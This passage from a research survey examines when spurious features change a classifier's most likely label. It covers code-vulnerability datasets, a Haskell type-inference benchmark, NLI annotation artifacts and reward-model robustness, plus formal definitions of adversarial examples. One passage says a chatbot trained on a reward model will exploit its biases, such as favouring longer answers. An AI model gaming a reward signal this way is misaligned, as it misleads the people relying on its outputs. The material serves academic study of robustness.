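| Devign | 47.9% | 65% | 62% | 68% |
| DiverseVul | 5.4% | 10% | 11% | 48% |

Word counts are very informative on BigVul, but on DiverseVul they barely beat flagging everything as vulnerable. On Devign they do slightly worse than flagging everything, so accuracy is the better measure there. Word counts reach 63.2% accuracy, while always answering "secure" would reach about 52%.

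A word count is partly semantic, though, because it includes not only variable names, which anyone can change, but also operators and the names of called functions, which affect what the code does. Between 35% and 61% of the sampled "vulnerable" functions in each dataset had no confirmed flaw, often because the datasets label as vulnerable every function that a security patch touched. The words may therefore partly predict which code developers touch when they fix something. The study shows that coarse clues can produce high scores on two of the three datasets. This makes it plausible that a semantics-preserving edit could change the most likely label, but nobody compared functions that behave the same and differ only in words that a programmer could freely replace.

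### Names as evidence for a limited reader

In some tasks the code settles the answer completely, and models still do much worse without informative names. He, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Program Semantics Reasoning with Type Inference in System F*, built a benchmark called TF-Bench from 188 functions in the standard library of Haskell, a programming language. A model sees a function's code, along with the types of everything the code uses, and must work out the function's own type, meaning what kinds of values it accepts and returns. A second version of the benchmark replaces every informative name with a letter and a number. A made-up miniature task would look like this before and after:

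```
plus :: Int -> Int -> Int
double x = plus x x
double ::

f1 :: T1 -> T1 -> T1
f2 x = f1 x x
f2 ::
```

The first answer is "Int -> Int" and the second is "T1 -> T1", and the reasoning is the same for both. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 90.42% of the original tasks right but only 55.85% of the renamed ones. GPT-4o fell from 84.57% to 38.12%. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the figures are weak evidence of how current models would do.

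Every task includes all the information needed to deduce the type, and a compiler can check the answer. By the independence condition, a name then can't change the most likely answer for anyone who takes the whole of the code into account. But that requires working out what the code implies, which takes time. A reader who has only partly worked it out is in a different position. Write S for the code, N for the names, Y for the answer, and c(S) for what the reader has deduced so far. Even if

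P(Y | S, N) = P(Y | S)

it doesn't follow that

P(Y | c(S), N) = P(Y | c(S))

Suppose someone skims a function called "isEmpty" and can't tell whether it returns a number or a true-or-false value. Based only on the code they understood, they put the probability of a number at 60%. Suppose also that half of all functions that return true or false have names beginning with "is", compared with 1% of those that return a number. The likelihood ratio is 50, so the name raises the probability of a true-or-false value from 40% to 97%. If someone renames the function "f7", the reader's best guess goes back to "number". Both guesses are rational, although the function behaves the same under either name. Working through the code would remove the last 3% of doubt, but a reader with a thousand functions to check may do better to trust the clear names and spend the time on the unclear ones.

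If names save a model some of the work, extra computation should help more when they are missing. He and colleagues tested three models with and without a mode in which the model reasons at length before it answers:

| Model | Original names, without → with reasoning | Names replaced, without → with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 87.77% → 90.42% | 46.81% → 55.85% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78.19% → 83.51% | 30.32% → 51.06% |
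| Qwen3 235B | 80.49% → 86.70% | 35.64% → 44.15% |

All three gained more percentage points on the renamed tasks, but they also had more room to improve there. As a share of the remaining errors, only Gemini's gain was larger on the renamed tasks, so the support for this explanation is modest.

Memory is another possible explanation. The models had probably seen these standard library functions in training, and may recall a function's type from its familiar name without deducing it. He and colleagues replaced the names partly to prevent this. A model may also confuse f1, f2 and f3 when it would not confuse "plus" and "double".

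Older code models also had trouble recognising equivalent programs. *What can Large Language Models Capture about Code Functional Equivalence?* (Maveli, Vergari and Cohen, 2024) tested eight general and code-specific language models on pairs of Python programs. About 42% of the pairs were equivalent, so random scores would give an average precision of about 42%. One model reached 71%, but the other seven got between 34% and 51%, no better than simple measures of how much text two programs share. A model that can't recognise two programs as equivalent is unlikely to treat them alike. The experiment doesn't test whether names predict anything.

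The difference between what an input implies and what a reader can work out also affects the result on encrypted malware. Aghakhani and colleagues stored the decryption key in each packed file, so someone with the file and enough time could recover the whole program, and its size would no longer matter much. Size changes the most likely label given the features that the detector extracts, but perhaps not given the raw bytes. Similarly, TF-Bench shows that models rely on names and that names could change the best guess of a reader with limited time, but it doesn't show that names change the most likely label given the full code.

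### Sentences written to order

Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction), or does neither (neutral). For the SNLI dataset, paid workers read a premise and wrote one hypothesis of each kind.

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses without their premises. It was right 67.0% of the time on SNLI, where always guessing the most common label would be right 34.3% of the time. On MultiNLI, a later dataset with more varied sources, it reached about 53%, compared with 35% for that baseline.

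The workers' writing habits differed by label. To contradict a premise quickly, they often wrote "nobody" or "never", or said that someone was sleeping. For an entailment, they replaced "dog" with "animal" or deleted words. For a neutral sentence, they added a reason or a purpose. Half of the hypotheses with at least 12 tokens, counting words and punctuation marks, were neutral, and about half of those with five or fewer were entailments. Some of these habits may have come from the instructions, which gave an example premise about two dogs running through a field. Its entailment mentioned "animals outdoors", and its neutral sentence had puppies running "to catch a stick".

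This is the classic partial-input baseline, and its results are easy to overinterpret. The hypothesis carries half of the meaning, so most of the clues are semantic features. Adding "not" to a sentence, for example, changes what it says. A cleaner test would replace a telltale word and keep the meaning. Suppose the premise describes a man on a stage, and someone rewrites the hypothesis "The stage is not occupied" as "The stage is empty". The negation is gone, but the hypothesis still contradicts the premise, and anyone who reads both will say so. The artifacts are a fault in how the examples are distributed. As Gururangan and colleagues point out, they don't make any single example incorrect.

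The wording could still change the most likely label where the premise leaves room for doubt. Writers were asked for sentences that were "definitely" true or that "might be" true, and people can disagree about which description fits. In borderline cases, the length of the hypothesis is some evidence of which kind of sentence its writer meant to produce. The 67% figure doesn't measure how many such cases there are.

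To see whether full models used the same clues, the researchers split the test set into examples that the hypothesis-only classifier got right and those it got wrong. The best of three models scored 93.4% on the first group and 72.7% on the second. The researchers took this gap as evidence that the models relied heavily on artifacts. It probably is, but the second group may also contain more ambiguous pairs, which would be hard for any model.

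Removing these clues from a finished dataset is difficult. Deleting every contradiction that contains "no" leaves the word mostly in the other two classes, so it becomes a clue that the label is not contradiction. Later dataset builders tried to prevent such clues instead. *HypoNLI* (2020) describes adversarial filtering, which discards examples that a model finds too easy, and annotation over several rounds. Both methods make data collection slower and more expensive.

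Using language models as writers hasn't removed the problem. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that hypothesis-only classifiers also do well on sentences written by language models. Classifiers trained on one model's sentences did much better on those of other models than on SNLI, which suggests that the models' writing has similar patterns. Researchers also still use SNLI, where *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) finds "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" among the strongest signs of a contradiction. These studies show that the clues exist and that models can rely on them. But for most pairs, the premise and hypothesis together determine the label, so there is little reason to think that a faithful rewording would change it.

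### Preferences between answers

Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, which scores each answer. The reward model learns from examples of people's judgements, typically pairs of answers in which someone has marked the better one. Because the label is a preference, it is less obvious here which features lack meaning.

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) altered pairs of answers from an existing benchmark, RewardBench, in 28 ways that should not change which answer is better. Some alterations were paraphrases or typing errors. Others were more adversarial, such as writing "# bad" after every line of the better program and "# good" after every line of the worse one. All ten highly ranked reward models tested lost accuracy, and some alterations pushed models below the 50% expected from guessing. Among the seven models that score answers directly, the one with the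 highest original accuracy lost first place under 18 of the 28 alterations. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) repeated the test on reward models built from Gemma and Qwen models and also reported large losses from minor edits.

In the mathematics questions, the better answer always gave its final result in a box, and the worse one always put it under the heading "Answer". A partial-input baseline that checked only for the box would therefore be right every time. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, one model's accuracy fell from over 95% to 73%. It would have fallen to zero if the model had relied on format alone, so the model's choices still depended on content for most questions. The worse answer was still wrong after its result was boxed. The benchmark contains no boxed wrong answers, so it doesn't show how people would have labelled one, but someone asked for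 the right answer would presumably still reject it.

Style is harder to dismiss when both answers are acceptable. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that putting quotation marks around an answer keeps its meaning but may make its style worse, which would justify a lower score. They therefore test mainly whether the ranking survives when both answers undergo the same change. A simple model of preferences explains why. Suppose people choose answer A over answer B when

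content advantage of A + style advantage of A > 0

If a change worsens the style of both answers by the same amount, neither the content term nor the style term changes. Swapping the answers' styles reverses the sign of the style term. If style mattered more than content, the swap changes which answer is preferred, and a good reward model should change its ranking too.

Whether length or formatting is a non-semantic feature therefore depends on the task. If the task is to predict which answer people will choose, and people like headings, then removing headings doesn't preserve meaning for that task. If the task is to find the more accurate answer, headings are irrelevant, and people's choices are an imperfect record of the correct label.

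In that second case, style can change the most likely recorded label. Wu and colleagues mention earlier work finding that people more often prefer longer responses, but they don't measure the strength of this tendency. Suppose, for illustration, that being longer gives an answer a likelihood ratio of 1.5 in favour of being chosen. If two answers are equally accurate, the longer one is more likely to be chosen. If one answer is right and the other wrong, and people choose the right one 90% of the time, the odds in its favour are 9 to 1, and the effect of length is too small to reverse them.

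The researchers also trained a reward model to give an answer and its paraphrase similar scores. They compared it with a standard one on the original pairs and on the altered ones:

| Kind of question | Standard, original | Standard, altered | Trained on paraphrases, original | Trained on paraphrases, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
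| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

Training on paraphrases lowered accuracy on the original pairs in every category, by 1.7 to 5.7 points. Some of this loss may come from no longer using style as a clue, but a side effect of the training method could produce the same loss. Accuracy on the altered pairs rose, except on safety questions. When the researchers used the new model to select a chatbot's answers or train the chatbot, another language model preferred the results in up to 59% of comparisons. The judging model has its own biases. Controlling more strictly for length made little difference, but the researchers note that human judges might give a fuller picture.

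A chatbot trained to get high scores will exploit any bias in the reward model, much as ransomware authors would copy a pattern that gets programs past a detector. If longer answers score better, it will make its answers longer, including the bad ones, and length will stop being evidence of quality. *reWordBench* gives good evidence that reward models rely on format in the mathematics questions, and that their rankings are unstable more generally. To show that a rewrite changes the most likely preference, researchers would have to ask people to judge the rewritten pairs.

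## What counts as an adversarial example when the most likely label changes

When a ransomware author copies the zip tools' secret pattern, the program's most likely label becomes "zip tool". The Bayes-optimal detector outputs that label, which is wrong because the program is still ransomware. Researchers define adversarial examples in at least four ways, and whether this program counts as one depends on the definition.

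### Four definitions

Let x be an input with correct label y, z an input that an attacker can reach from x, and f the classifier under attack. The four definitions differ in what they compare the answer f(z) with. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) sorts the definitions in use into three main kinds on this basis. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) studies two of the three under other names. *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (Suggala, Prasad and colleagues, 2019) adds a reference classifier g, such as human vision, to decide whether the change from x to z altered the label.

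| Definition | z is an adversarial example for f if | Names in these papers |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed label | f(z) ≠ y | corrupted instance; constant in the ball |
| Changed prediction | f(z) ≠ f(x) | prediction change |
| Error at the new point | f(z) ≠ c(z) | error region; exact in the ball |
| Reference classifier | f(x) = g(x), g(z) = g(x) and f(z) ≠ g(x) | adversarial with respect to a base classifier |

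Diochnos et al. and Gourdeau et al. assume that a function c gives every input its true label, so they write c(x) for y. Each condition also yields a measure of adversarial risk, the share of inputs x from which an attacker can reach at least one z that meets the condition. The papers limit the attacker by distance, but the conditions work equally well with feasible sets defined by rules.

Two cases show where the definitions differ. In the first, adding the pattern to ransomware changes the Bayes-optimal detector's output. In the second, closing the loops of a handwritten 3 turns it into an 8, and a classifier's output changes from "3" to "8".

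| Definition | Is the ransomware with the pattern an adversarial example? | Is the redrawn digit? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed label | Yes | Yes |
| Changed prediction | Yes | Yes |
| Error at the new point | Depends on how one defines c | No |
| Reference: the Bayes-optimal classifier | No | No |
| Reference: a person who runs the program or looks at the digit | Yes | No |

The first two definitions count it as a mistake when a classifier labels an 8 as an 8. Only the definition in the last row matches what most people would say about both cases.

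### When the definitions agree

Diochnos and colleagues give conditions under which the definitions agree. If c(z) = c(x) for every z the attacker can reach, the fixed-label definition is the same as error at the new point. If f is also right about x, the changed-prediction definition agrees with both. Both conditions may be nearly true for photographs with changes too small to see. Diochnos and colleagues accept that researchers who don't know c(z) may use the other definitions as approximations, but want to keep the approximation separate from the definition.

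The approximation can be very poor. Diochnos and colleagues study rules that label a string of yes-or-no features "positive" if every feature on some list is present. Suppose the true list has 5 features, a learned rule lists those 5 and 95 superfluous ones, and all strings are equally likely. By their formula, an attacker must flip 50 features on average to change the learned rule's prediction, so the rule looks very robust. But making the rule wrong takes at most 6 flips, and usually two or three, because the attacker only has to make the 5 true features present and one of the other 95 absent. If a rule with 100 features is instead exactly right, changing its prediction still takes 50 flips on average, but no number of flips can make it wrong.

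Classifiers can still be vulnerable when an attack succeeds only if the predicted label is wrong for the changed input. Diochnos and colleagues also prove that if all strings of 10,000 bits are equally likely, an attacker who can change about 117 bits can raise any classifier's error from 1% to 50%. They acknowledge that such results do not cover distributions of images or sounds.

Gourdeau and colleagues object to the fixed-label definition because even the true labelling function, c, can fail it. Their example is a parity function, which labels a string of bits according to whether the number of 1s in certain positions is odd or even. Changing one of those bits changes the true label, so c has a fixed-label risk of 100%. When the attacker can make larger changes, other functions have the same problem. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) describes the extreme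 case, in which the attacker can turn any input into any other. A classifier that always gives the same answer then has the lowest fixed-label risk, whereas c has the lowest risk of error at the new point. For similar reasons, *Sample Complexity Bounds for Robustly Learning Decision Lists against Evasion Attacks* (2022) uses error at the new point for problems in which many inputs lie close to the boundary between labels.

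Some researchers define robustness without reference to the true label. *A general framework for defining and optimizing robustness* (2020) treats robustness as "orthogonal to accuracy" and links the two only through an explicit extra assumption about labels. Changed predictions are then a legitimate measure of robustness, and counting them requires no labels. But a classifier that always gives the same answer is perfectly robust under this definition, which is why *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* does not use it.

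### A labelling function that may not exist

The error-at-the-new-point definition handles the redrawn digit well, but it needs a function c that gives each input one true label. In the ransomware example, 180 zip tools and 8 pieces of ransomware share the feature vector z, so no function of the features can label them all correctly. Gourdeau and colleagues note that the fixed-label definition still works without a target function, because it requires only the label of the attacker's original input.

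We could fix the definition by letting c(z) be the most likely label of z, or by letting c depend on the program itself instead of its features, but the two choices give very different results. The table below compares the Bayes-optimal detector with one that ignores the pattern and labels all 1,000 programs ransomware. We assume that programmers can add the pattern or leave a program unchanged, but cannot remove the pattern.

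| Definition | Adversarial risk of the Bayes-optimal detector | Adversarial risk of the detector that ignores the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed label | 82.0% | 20.0% |
| Changed prediction | 81.2% | 0% |
| Error at the new point, c = most likely label | 0% | 100% |
| Error at the new point, c = what the program is | 82.0% | 20.0% |
| Reference: the Bayes-optimal detector | 0% | 0% |
| Reference: someone who runs the program | 79.2% | 0% |

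If c is the most likely label, the detector that any ransomware author can fool gets a perfect score, and the one that nobody can fool with the pattern gets the worst possible score. The second detector scores this badly because every program either has the pattern or can be given it, and the detector gives programs with the pattern the less likely label.

If c depends on the program, the risks are the same as under the fixed-label definition, because adding the pattern doesn't change what a program is. Both figures include ordinary mistakes, since the Bayes-optimal detector is already wrong about 28 unmodified programs. A reference that observes behaviour excludes these, which gives 79.2% instead of 82.0%. The changed-prediction figure of 81.2% includes 20 zip tools that originally lacked the pattern, even though adding it corrects the detector's answer for them.

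It may be impossible to learn the true labelling function from clean data, even when one exists. Gourdeau and colleagues imagine data in which two features always have the same value, and the label equals one of them. A learner can predict every clean label perfectly without knowing which feature determines it. But if an attacker changes one of the features, the two possible labelling functions disagree on the new input, so any classifier is wrong there under one of them. If each feature were equally likely to determine the label, the classifier's expected adversarial risk would be at least 50%, however much data it learned from.

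One of those features could be a program's behaviour and the other a meaningless pattern that, so far, every zip tool has and no ransomware has. Someone who understands programs knows which feature matters, but the clean distribution contains no program with only one of them. The most likely label for such a program is therefore undefined, so a Bayes-optimal reference can't determine which feature matters either.

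### What the reference can see

Suggala and colleagues introduced the reference classifier for cases like the redrawn digit. They argue that a classifier shouldn't be penalized for changing its answer if the true label has changed. They also require f to agree with g at x, since a mistake f makes before the attack is an ordinary error.

They then assume that g is Bayes-optimal, because people usually supply the labels for a task and researchers also judge robustness by what people see. On this view, the human labeller is both the reference and a Bayes-optimal classifier. This is plausible for clear photographs, where the person and the classifier work from the same pixels. It does not hold for the ransomware, because an analyst who runs the program knows something that its feature vector does not contain. The analyst's label is the same before and after the change, so the attack succeeds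 if the analyst is the reference, but the Bayes-optimal detector's label changes, so by that reference there was no attack.

Suggala and colleagues define f and g on the same inputs, so a reference that runs the program fits their definition only if x is the whole program and f ignores most of it.

Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, apply the same three conditions to graphs, where a classifier labels a node using its features and its links to other nodes. People can't easily tell by looking whether a change to a large graph preserved its meaning, so Gosch and colleagues generate artificial graphs with known probabilities and use the Bayes-optimal classifier as the closest available substitute for an all-knowing judge. They count a node's semantic content as changed when its most likely class changes.

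But their procedure draws a node's class first and then draws its links according to that class. Suppose two nodes are linked with probability 6% if they belong to the same class and 2% otherwise. Adding a link to a node of the other class then multiplies the odds in favour of that class by about 3.1, which may be enough to change the most likely class, even though the class that the procedure drew stays the same. Like the pattern in the zip tools, the link is a consequence of the label. Gosch and colleagues' reference is suitable for their purpose, which is to study what can be inferred about the node from the graph. Someone who cares about the node's actual class, for example whether an account that adds links to honest ones is fraudulent, would need another reference.

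### Why the trade-off disappears

Suggala and colleagues use their definition to argue that accuracy and robustness do not conflict. Write R(f) for a classifier's ordinary error and A(f) for its adversarial risk relative to g. Their first theorem concerns classifiers that minimize

R(f) + λ A(f)

where λ ≥ 0 is the weight on robustness. If g is Bayes-optimal and f can be any function of the input, every classifier that minimizes this sum is Bayes-optimal, whatever the value of λ.

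For errors counted as right or wrong, this follows almost immediately from the definition:

1. Let f = g. An adversarial example would need g(z) = g(x) and f(z) ≠ g(x), which is impossible if f and g are the same function. So A(g) = 0.
2. Since g is Bayes-optimal, R(g) is the lowest possible ordinary error.
3. A(f) is never negative, so no classifier can make the sum smaller than R(g).
4. Any classifier that achieves this minimum must have R(f) = R(g), which makes it Bayes-optimal too.

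The argument uses no facts about images, programs or attackers. The trade-off disappears because the definition no longer counts an attack that changes the most likely label. On the 1,000 programs, the definition leads to the detector that uses the pattern, which has a clean accuracy of 97.2% and an adversarial risk of zero. But a ransomware author can still get past that detector by copying the pattern.

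A second part of the theorem covers the losses that training usually minimizes. These are smooth substitutes for the number of errors, such as the logistic loss, and they also depend on how confident the classifier is. The Bayes-optimal classifier's confidence can vary within a feasible set, so step 1 no longer works. Suggala and colleagues prove that the minimizers are still Bayes-optimal if the probability of the more likely label exceeds 1/2 by at least some fixed amount for almost every input.

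Suggala and colleagues point out that the trade-off returns if the reference is not Bayes-optimal. For the 1,000 programs and a reference that observes behaviour, the sum is 0.028 + 0.792λ for the detector that uses the pattern and 0.200 for the one that ignores it, so the second detector is better once λ exceeds about 0.22. The two detectors are also equally accurate when about 22% of ransomware copies the pattern, so λ here acts as a guess about how many attackers will adapt. If the detector could observe behaviour as well, the theorem would apply again.

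Suggala and colleagues also prove that the usual fixed-label definition gives the same result if some Bayes-optimal classifier satisfies a margin condition, meaning that an attacker can almost never reach a z whose most likely label differs from that of x. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) gives a similar condition, under which ordinary and adversarial training lead to the same classifier with unlimited data. Chowdhury and Urner prove that the lowest possible error under attack equals the Bayes error only if such a margin exists.

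Suggala and colleagues tested their result on inputs spread over two squares with a gap of 2 between them. In one square, 70% of labels were +1, and in the other, 70% were −1. When the attacker could move inputs by at most 1 in each direction, adversarial training gave an ordinary error of 30%, the lowest possible. When the attacker could move them farther, the error could be higher.

Without a margin, a large enough λ leads to classifiers that are not Bayes-optimal. In Frank's example, where the most likely label changes at 0, switching labels at that point minimizes the sum only if λ is at most 1. For larger values, switching at 0.2 or −0.2 gives a smaller sum but lowers clean accuracy by 5 points.

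Whether the fixed-label definition causes a real conflict therefore depends partly on the data. Suggala and colleagues left this question open for the sizes of change that researchers commonly use on image datasets. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* later found that the classes in such datasets are far enough apart to avoid the conflict, at least for the collected images. The ransomware example has no such separation between classes, because adding the pattern changes the most likely label for 81.2% of the programs.

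### Robustness that follows the distribution

Other researchers accept that a classifier should change its answer when the most likely label changes, and they adjust the amount of robustness they require to allow for this. In *Robustness Should Not Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Chowdhury and Urner (2022) argue that the data-generating process should determine whether a change of label is justified. Their 2021 version requires a classifier to label x correctly and to give the same answer throughout the largest ball around x on which a Bayes-optimal classifier's answer is constant.

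Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness*, independently made a similar proposal. They extend the Bayes-optimal classifier by giving each input that never occurs the most likely label of the nearest input that does. They require a classifier to be robust at x against every input z that is closer to x than to any input with a different most likely label.

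Suppose three equally common inputs lie on a line at 0, 1 and 11, with labels a, b and a. If all inputs share one radius, the balls around 0 and 1 overlap when it exceeds 0.5, so the input at 11 is also protected only within a distance of 0.5.

| Input | Label | Where the answer must stay constant, Chowdhury and Urner | Where it must stay constant, Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | a | −0.5 to 0.5 | everything below 0.5 |
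| 1 | b | 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.5 to 6 |
| 11 | a | 6 to 16 | everything above 6 |

Both proposals protect the input at 11 much better, and neither forces a classifier to give up accuracy. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri prove that their extended classifier is robust throughout these regions and as accurate as the Bayes-optimal one. They also prove that no equally accurate classifier can be robust on strictly larger regions around every input. As with Suggala and colleagues' theorem, the absence of a trade-off follows partly from the definition, since the regions stop where the most likely label changes. The proposals also specify what a classifier should do with inputs that never occur in clean data, which a Bayes-optimal reference alone does not. Suggala and colleagues show that when the data fill only part of the input space, two Bayes-optimal classifiers can disagree about altered versions of 95%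 of the inputs.

Neither proposal protects against the copied pattern. Both feature vectors occur on the clean distribution with different most likely labels, so both proposals allow a detector to classify them differently. The version of Chowdhury and Urner's rule that researchers can compute from data would require even less, because it sets the size of each ball to a fraction of the distance to the nearest example with another label. The programs without the pattern include ransomware and zip tools with identical features, so for them that distance is zero. Chowdhury and Urner's guarantee for training with these balls doesn't cover this case, because it assumes deterministic labels.

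Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, make the same kind of change to classifiers that report probabilities. Write p(x) for the true label probabilities at x and q(x) for those that the classifier reports. Adversarial training usually tries to minimize the average over x of

max over z in T(x) of KL(p(x) ‖ q(z))

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the second set of probabilities is from the first and is zero if they are equal. This compares the classifier's answer at z with the truth at x. Pang and colleagues call it a paradox that a classifier reporting exactly the true probabilities is not optimal by this measure. Their alternative, the self-consistent robust error or SCORE, compares the answer at z with the truth at z:

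max over z in T(x) of KL(p(z) ‖ q(z))

The two measures rank the ransomware detectors in opposite orders. The figures assume that programmers can both add and remove the pattern.

| Reported probability of ransomware | Usual robust error | SCORE |
|---|---|---|
| True values: 97.5% without the pattern, 4.3% with it | 3.04 | 0 |
| 80% for every program | 0.37 | 1.37 |

Pang and colleagues cannot minimize SCORE directly, because nobody knows the true probabilities for real images. They replace KL with a distance metric and prove that SCORE then differs from the usual error by at most C, the largest change in the true probabilities within the attacker's reach, averaged over inputs. Lowering the usual error therefore also limits SCORE. But if the usual error falls below C, the classifier has become smoother than the true probabilities, and SCORE is at least C minus the usual error. In their artificial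 example, C was about 0.12, and SCORE began to rise when the usual error fell to that value.

If the distance is the difference in the probability of ransomware, C is 0.93 for the 1,000 programs. SCORE can't exceed 1 on that scale, so the upper limit adds almost no information. The method is most useful where the true probabilities change little, which may well be true of small changes to photographs. Pang and colleagues got top results on a public leaderboard for image classifiers, but that leaderboard uses the fixed-label definition, since it tests whether attacks can move the answer away from the original label.

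### Whether purpose settles the choice

The right definition may depend on what people want from it. A security engineer cares about the label of the object, while someone who studies what networks learn may care about the distribution. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) support the security engineer's position in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. They argue that security research should start from a realistic attacker, and they adopt a broad definition in which an adversarial example is any input that an attacker designed to cause a mistake, whether or not it resembles another input.

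Gilmer and colleagues distinguish attackers by what they can submit. Some must make changes that people can't detect, while others only have to preserve the content. For example, someone who illegally streams a boxing match might crop the picture to evade automatic detection. Viewers can see the cropping but don't mind it. Suppose that most videos cropped in this way were fans' commentaries, so that "commentary" became the most likely label. The owner of the broadcast would lose just as much money, and would still consider the cropped stream an attack.

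Malware authors have even more freedom, because they can submit any program that does what they want. If they write the ransomware with the pattern from the start, there is no original x, so three of the four definitions have nothing to compare z with. The fourth, error at the new point, applies only if c depends on what the program is.

An engineer could try to keep the Bayes-optimal reference by including attackers' programs in the distribution. If enough ransomware carried the pattern, the most likely label for programs with it would again be "ransomware", and the attack would also count as an adversarial example under the Bayes-optimal reference. Gilmer and colleagues observe that any attack method that doesn't depend on the defender's model produces some distribution of inputs, which the defender can sample and learn from. But if attackers respond to each new detector, there is no fixed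 distribution, and so no fixed most likely label to use as a reference.

The Bayes-optimal reference is often the better choice for research on what networks learn. It let Richardson and Weiss attribute mistakes on slightly altered faces to their networks rather than to the data. The fixed-label definition would not distinguish those mistakes from ones that the Bayes-optimal classifier also makes.

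The choice of definition therefore depends largely on its purpose, but the two purposes are less separate than the reply suggests. An engineer whose detector is fooled by the copied pattern needs both measurements to decide what to do. The detector is vulnerable on 79.2% of the programs, judged by what the programs do, but it makes no avoidable mistake by the Bayes-optimal reference, so more data of the same kind won't help. The engineer has to give up some clean accuracy or record something new about each program, such as what it does when it runs. No purpose justifies penalizing a classifier for reading a redrawn 8 correctly, so anyone who uses the fixed-label definition has to restrict the attacker to changes that keep the correct label.

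Pichler and Tagliaferri (2026), in *Robust Classification in ML*, propose a logic in which a classification is robust at a point if it holds throughout some neighbourhood of that point. The neighbourhoods need not be balls of equal size, so the user can partly decide where to require robustness. For example, someone who builds a system for reading road signs might insist on robustness for clear stop signs but accept errors on parking signs or in very bad weather. The definition depends only on the classifier's own answers, so it belongs with the definitions based on changed predictions, and a detector that calls every program a zip tool is robust everywhere. The Bayes-optimal detector is not robust at any point if each neighbourhood contains versions of a program with and without the pattern.

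The same choice of definition arises for reward models that predict which of two answers people will prefer. If we test such a model on rewritten answers but score it against people's preference between the originals, we apply the fixed-label definition and so assume that the rewriting does not change which answer they prefer.

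## When the transformation changes the correct label

The fixed-label definition works only if the attacker's changes preserve the correct label. The same transformation can preserve the label for some inputs and change it for others. Tilting an 8, a 6 or a 4 by ten degrees doesn't change its label. An 8 turned upside down is still an 8, but a 6 becomes a 9 and a 4 is no longer a digit.

Suppose a researcher lets the attacker rotate digits by any angle and counts every changed answer as a mistake. A classifier can then do well only by giving 6s and 9s the same label. It should change its answer when someone turns a 6 into a 9, but training it to be robust may prevent that. The ransomware example has the opposite problem, because the Bayes-optimal detector changes its answer when the ransomware's author adds the pattern, although it should not.

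### Changing a digit with a few pixels

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, found this failure with changes much less drastic than a half turn. Write O(x) for the label that people give to an image x. If the classifier f labels x correctly, an invariance-based adversarial example is an altered image x* with

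f(x*) = f(x), O(x*) ≠ O(x) and ‖x* − x‖ ≤ ε

People must still see some digit in x*, so an unreadable smudge doesn't count. Without the limit ε, the attack would be trivial, because an attacker could replace an 8 with an image of any other digit that the classifier mistakes for an 8.

*Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) gives a simple example. Suppose a classifier first turns every pixel black or white, depending on whether its brightness is above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Most small changes then have no effect, so the classifier looks very robust. But someone could turn a white 1 on a black background into a 4 by adding grey strokes of brightness 0.4. A person would see the 4, but the classifier would turn the strokes black and still label the image a 1.

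Tramèr and colleagues made their altered digits automatically from MNIST. When the limit was on the number of changed pixels, the method had four steps:

1. Take a test image, such as an 8.
2. Shift and rotate the training images of other digits slightly, and find the one closest to the 8, perhaps a 3.
3. Find the pixels in which the two images differ, and sort them into clusters.
4. Copy only some of the clusters into the original image, to turn the 8 into a 3 with as few changes as possible.

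The successful images differed from the originals in about 26 of 784 pixels on average. A second kind of attack could change every pixel, but by at most 0.3 or 0.4. One of the researchers also altered 50 images by hand, using an image editor that enforced the limit.

Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of which were unaltered. They all gave the same label to 98 of 100 unaltered images. The researchers counted an alteration as successful if at least 70% of people gave the image the same new label.

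| Allowed change | Made automatically | Made by hand |
|---|---|---|
| A few pixels, by any amount | 55% | – |
| Every pixel, by up to 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| Every pixel, by up to 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

They next checked how often several classifiers agreed with people on the images whose label had changed. Each classifier was 99% accurate on unaltered digits.

| Classifier | A few pixels | Up to 0.3 | Up to 0.4 |
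|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| Adversarially trained against changes up to 0.3 | 56% | 0% | 16% |
| Binary-ABS, a defence that uses black-and-white images | 47% | 0% | 8% |

The ordinary network did poorly too, but the robust classifiers did worse in every column. The comparison uses only a few dozen images per column. The researchers also trained a series of networks against increasingly large changes, and the larger the changes, the less the networks agreed with people. Even networks trained against changes below 0.1 agreed with people less than an ordinary network did.

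A network with a mathematical guarantee of robustness can still mislabel images whose correct label has changed. One network was proven to keep the original label for at least 87% of test images under any change of up to 0.4. On the 100 automatically altered images, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the 50 images altered by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it only guarantees that the network keeps the original label, which is no longer the right one for many of these images.

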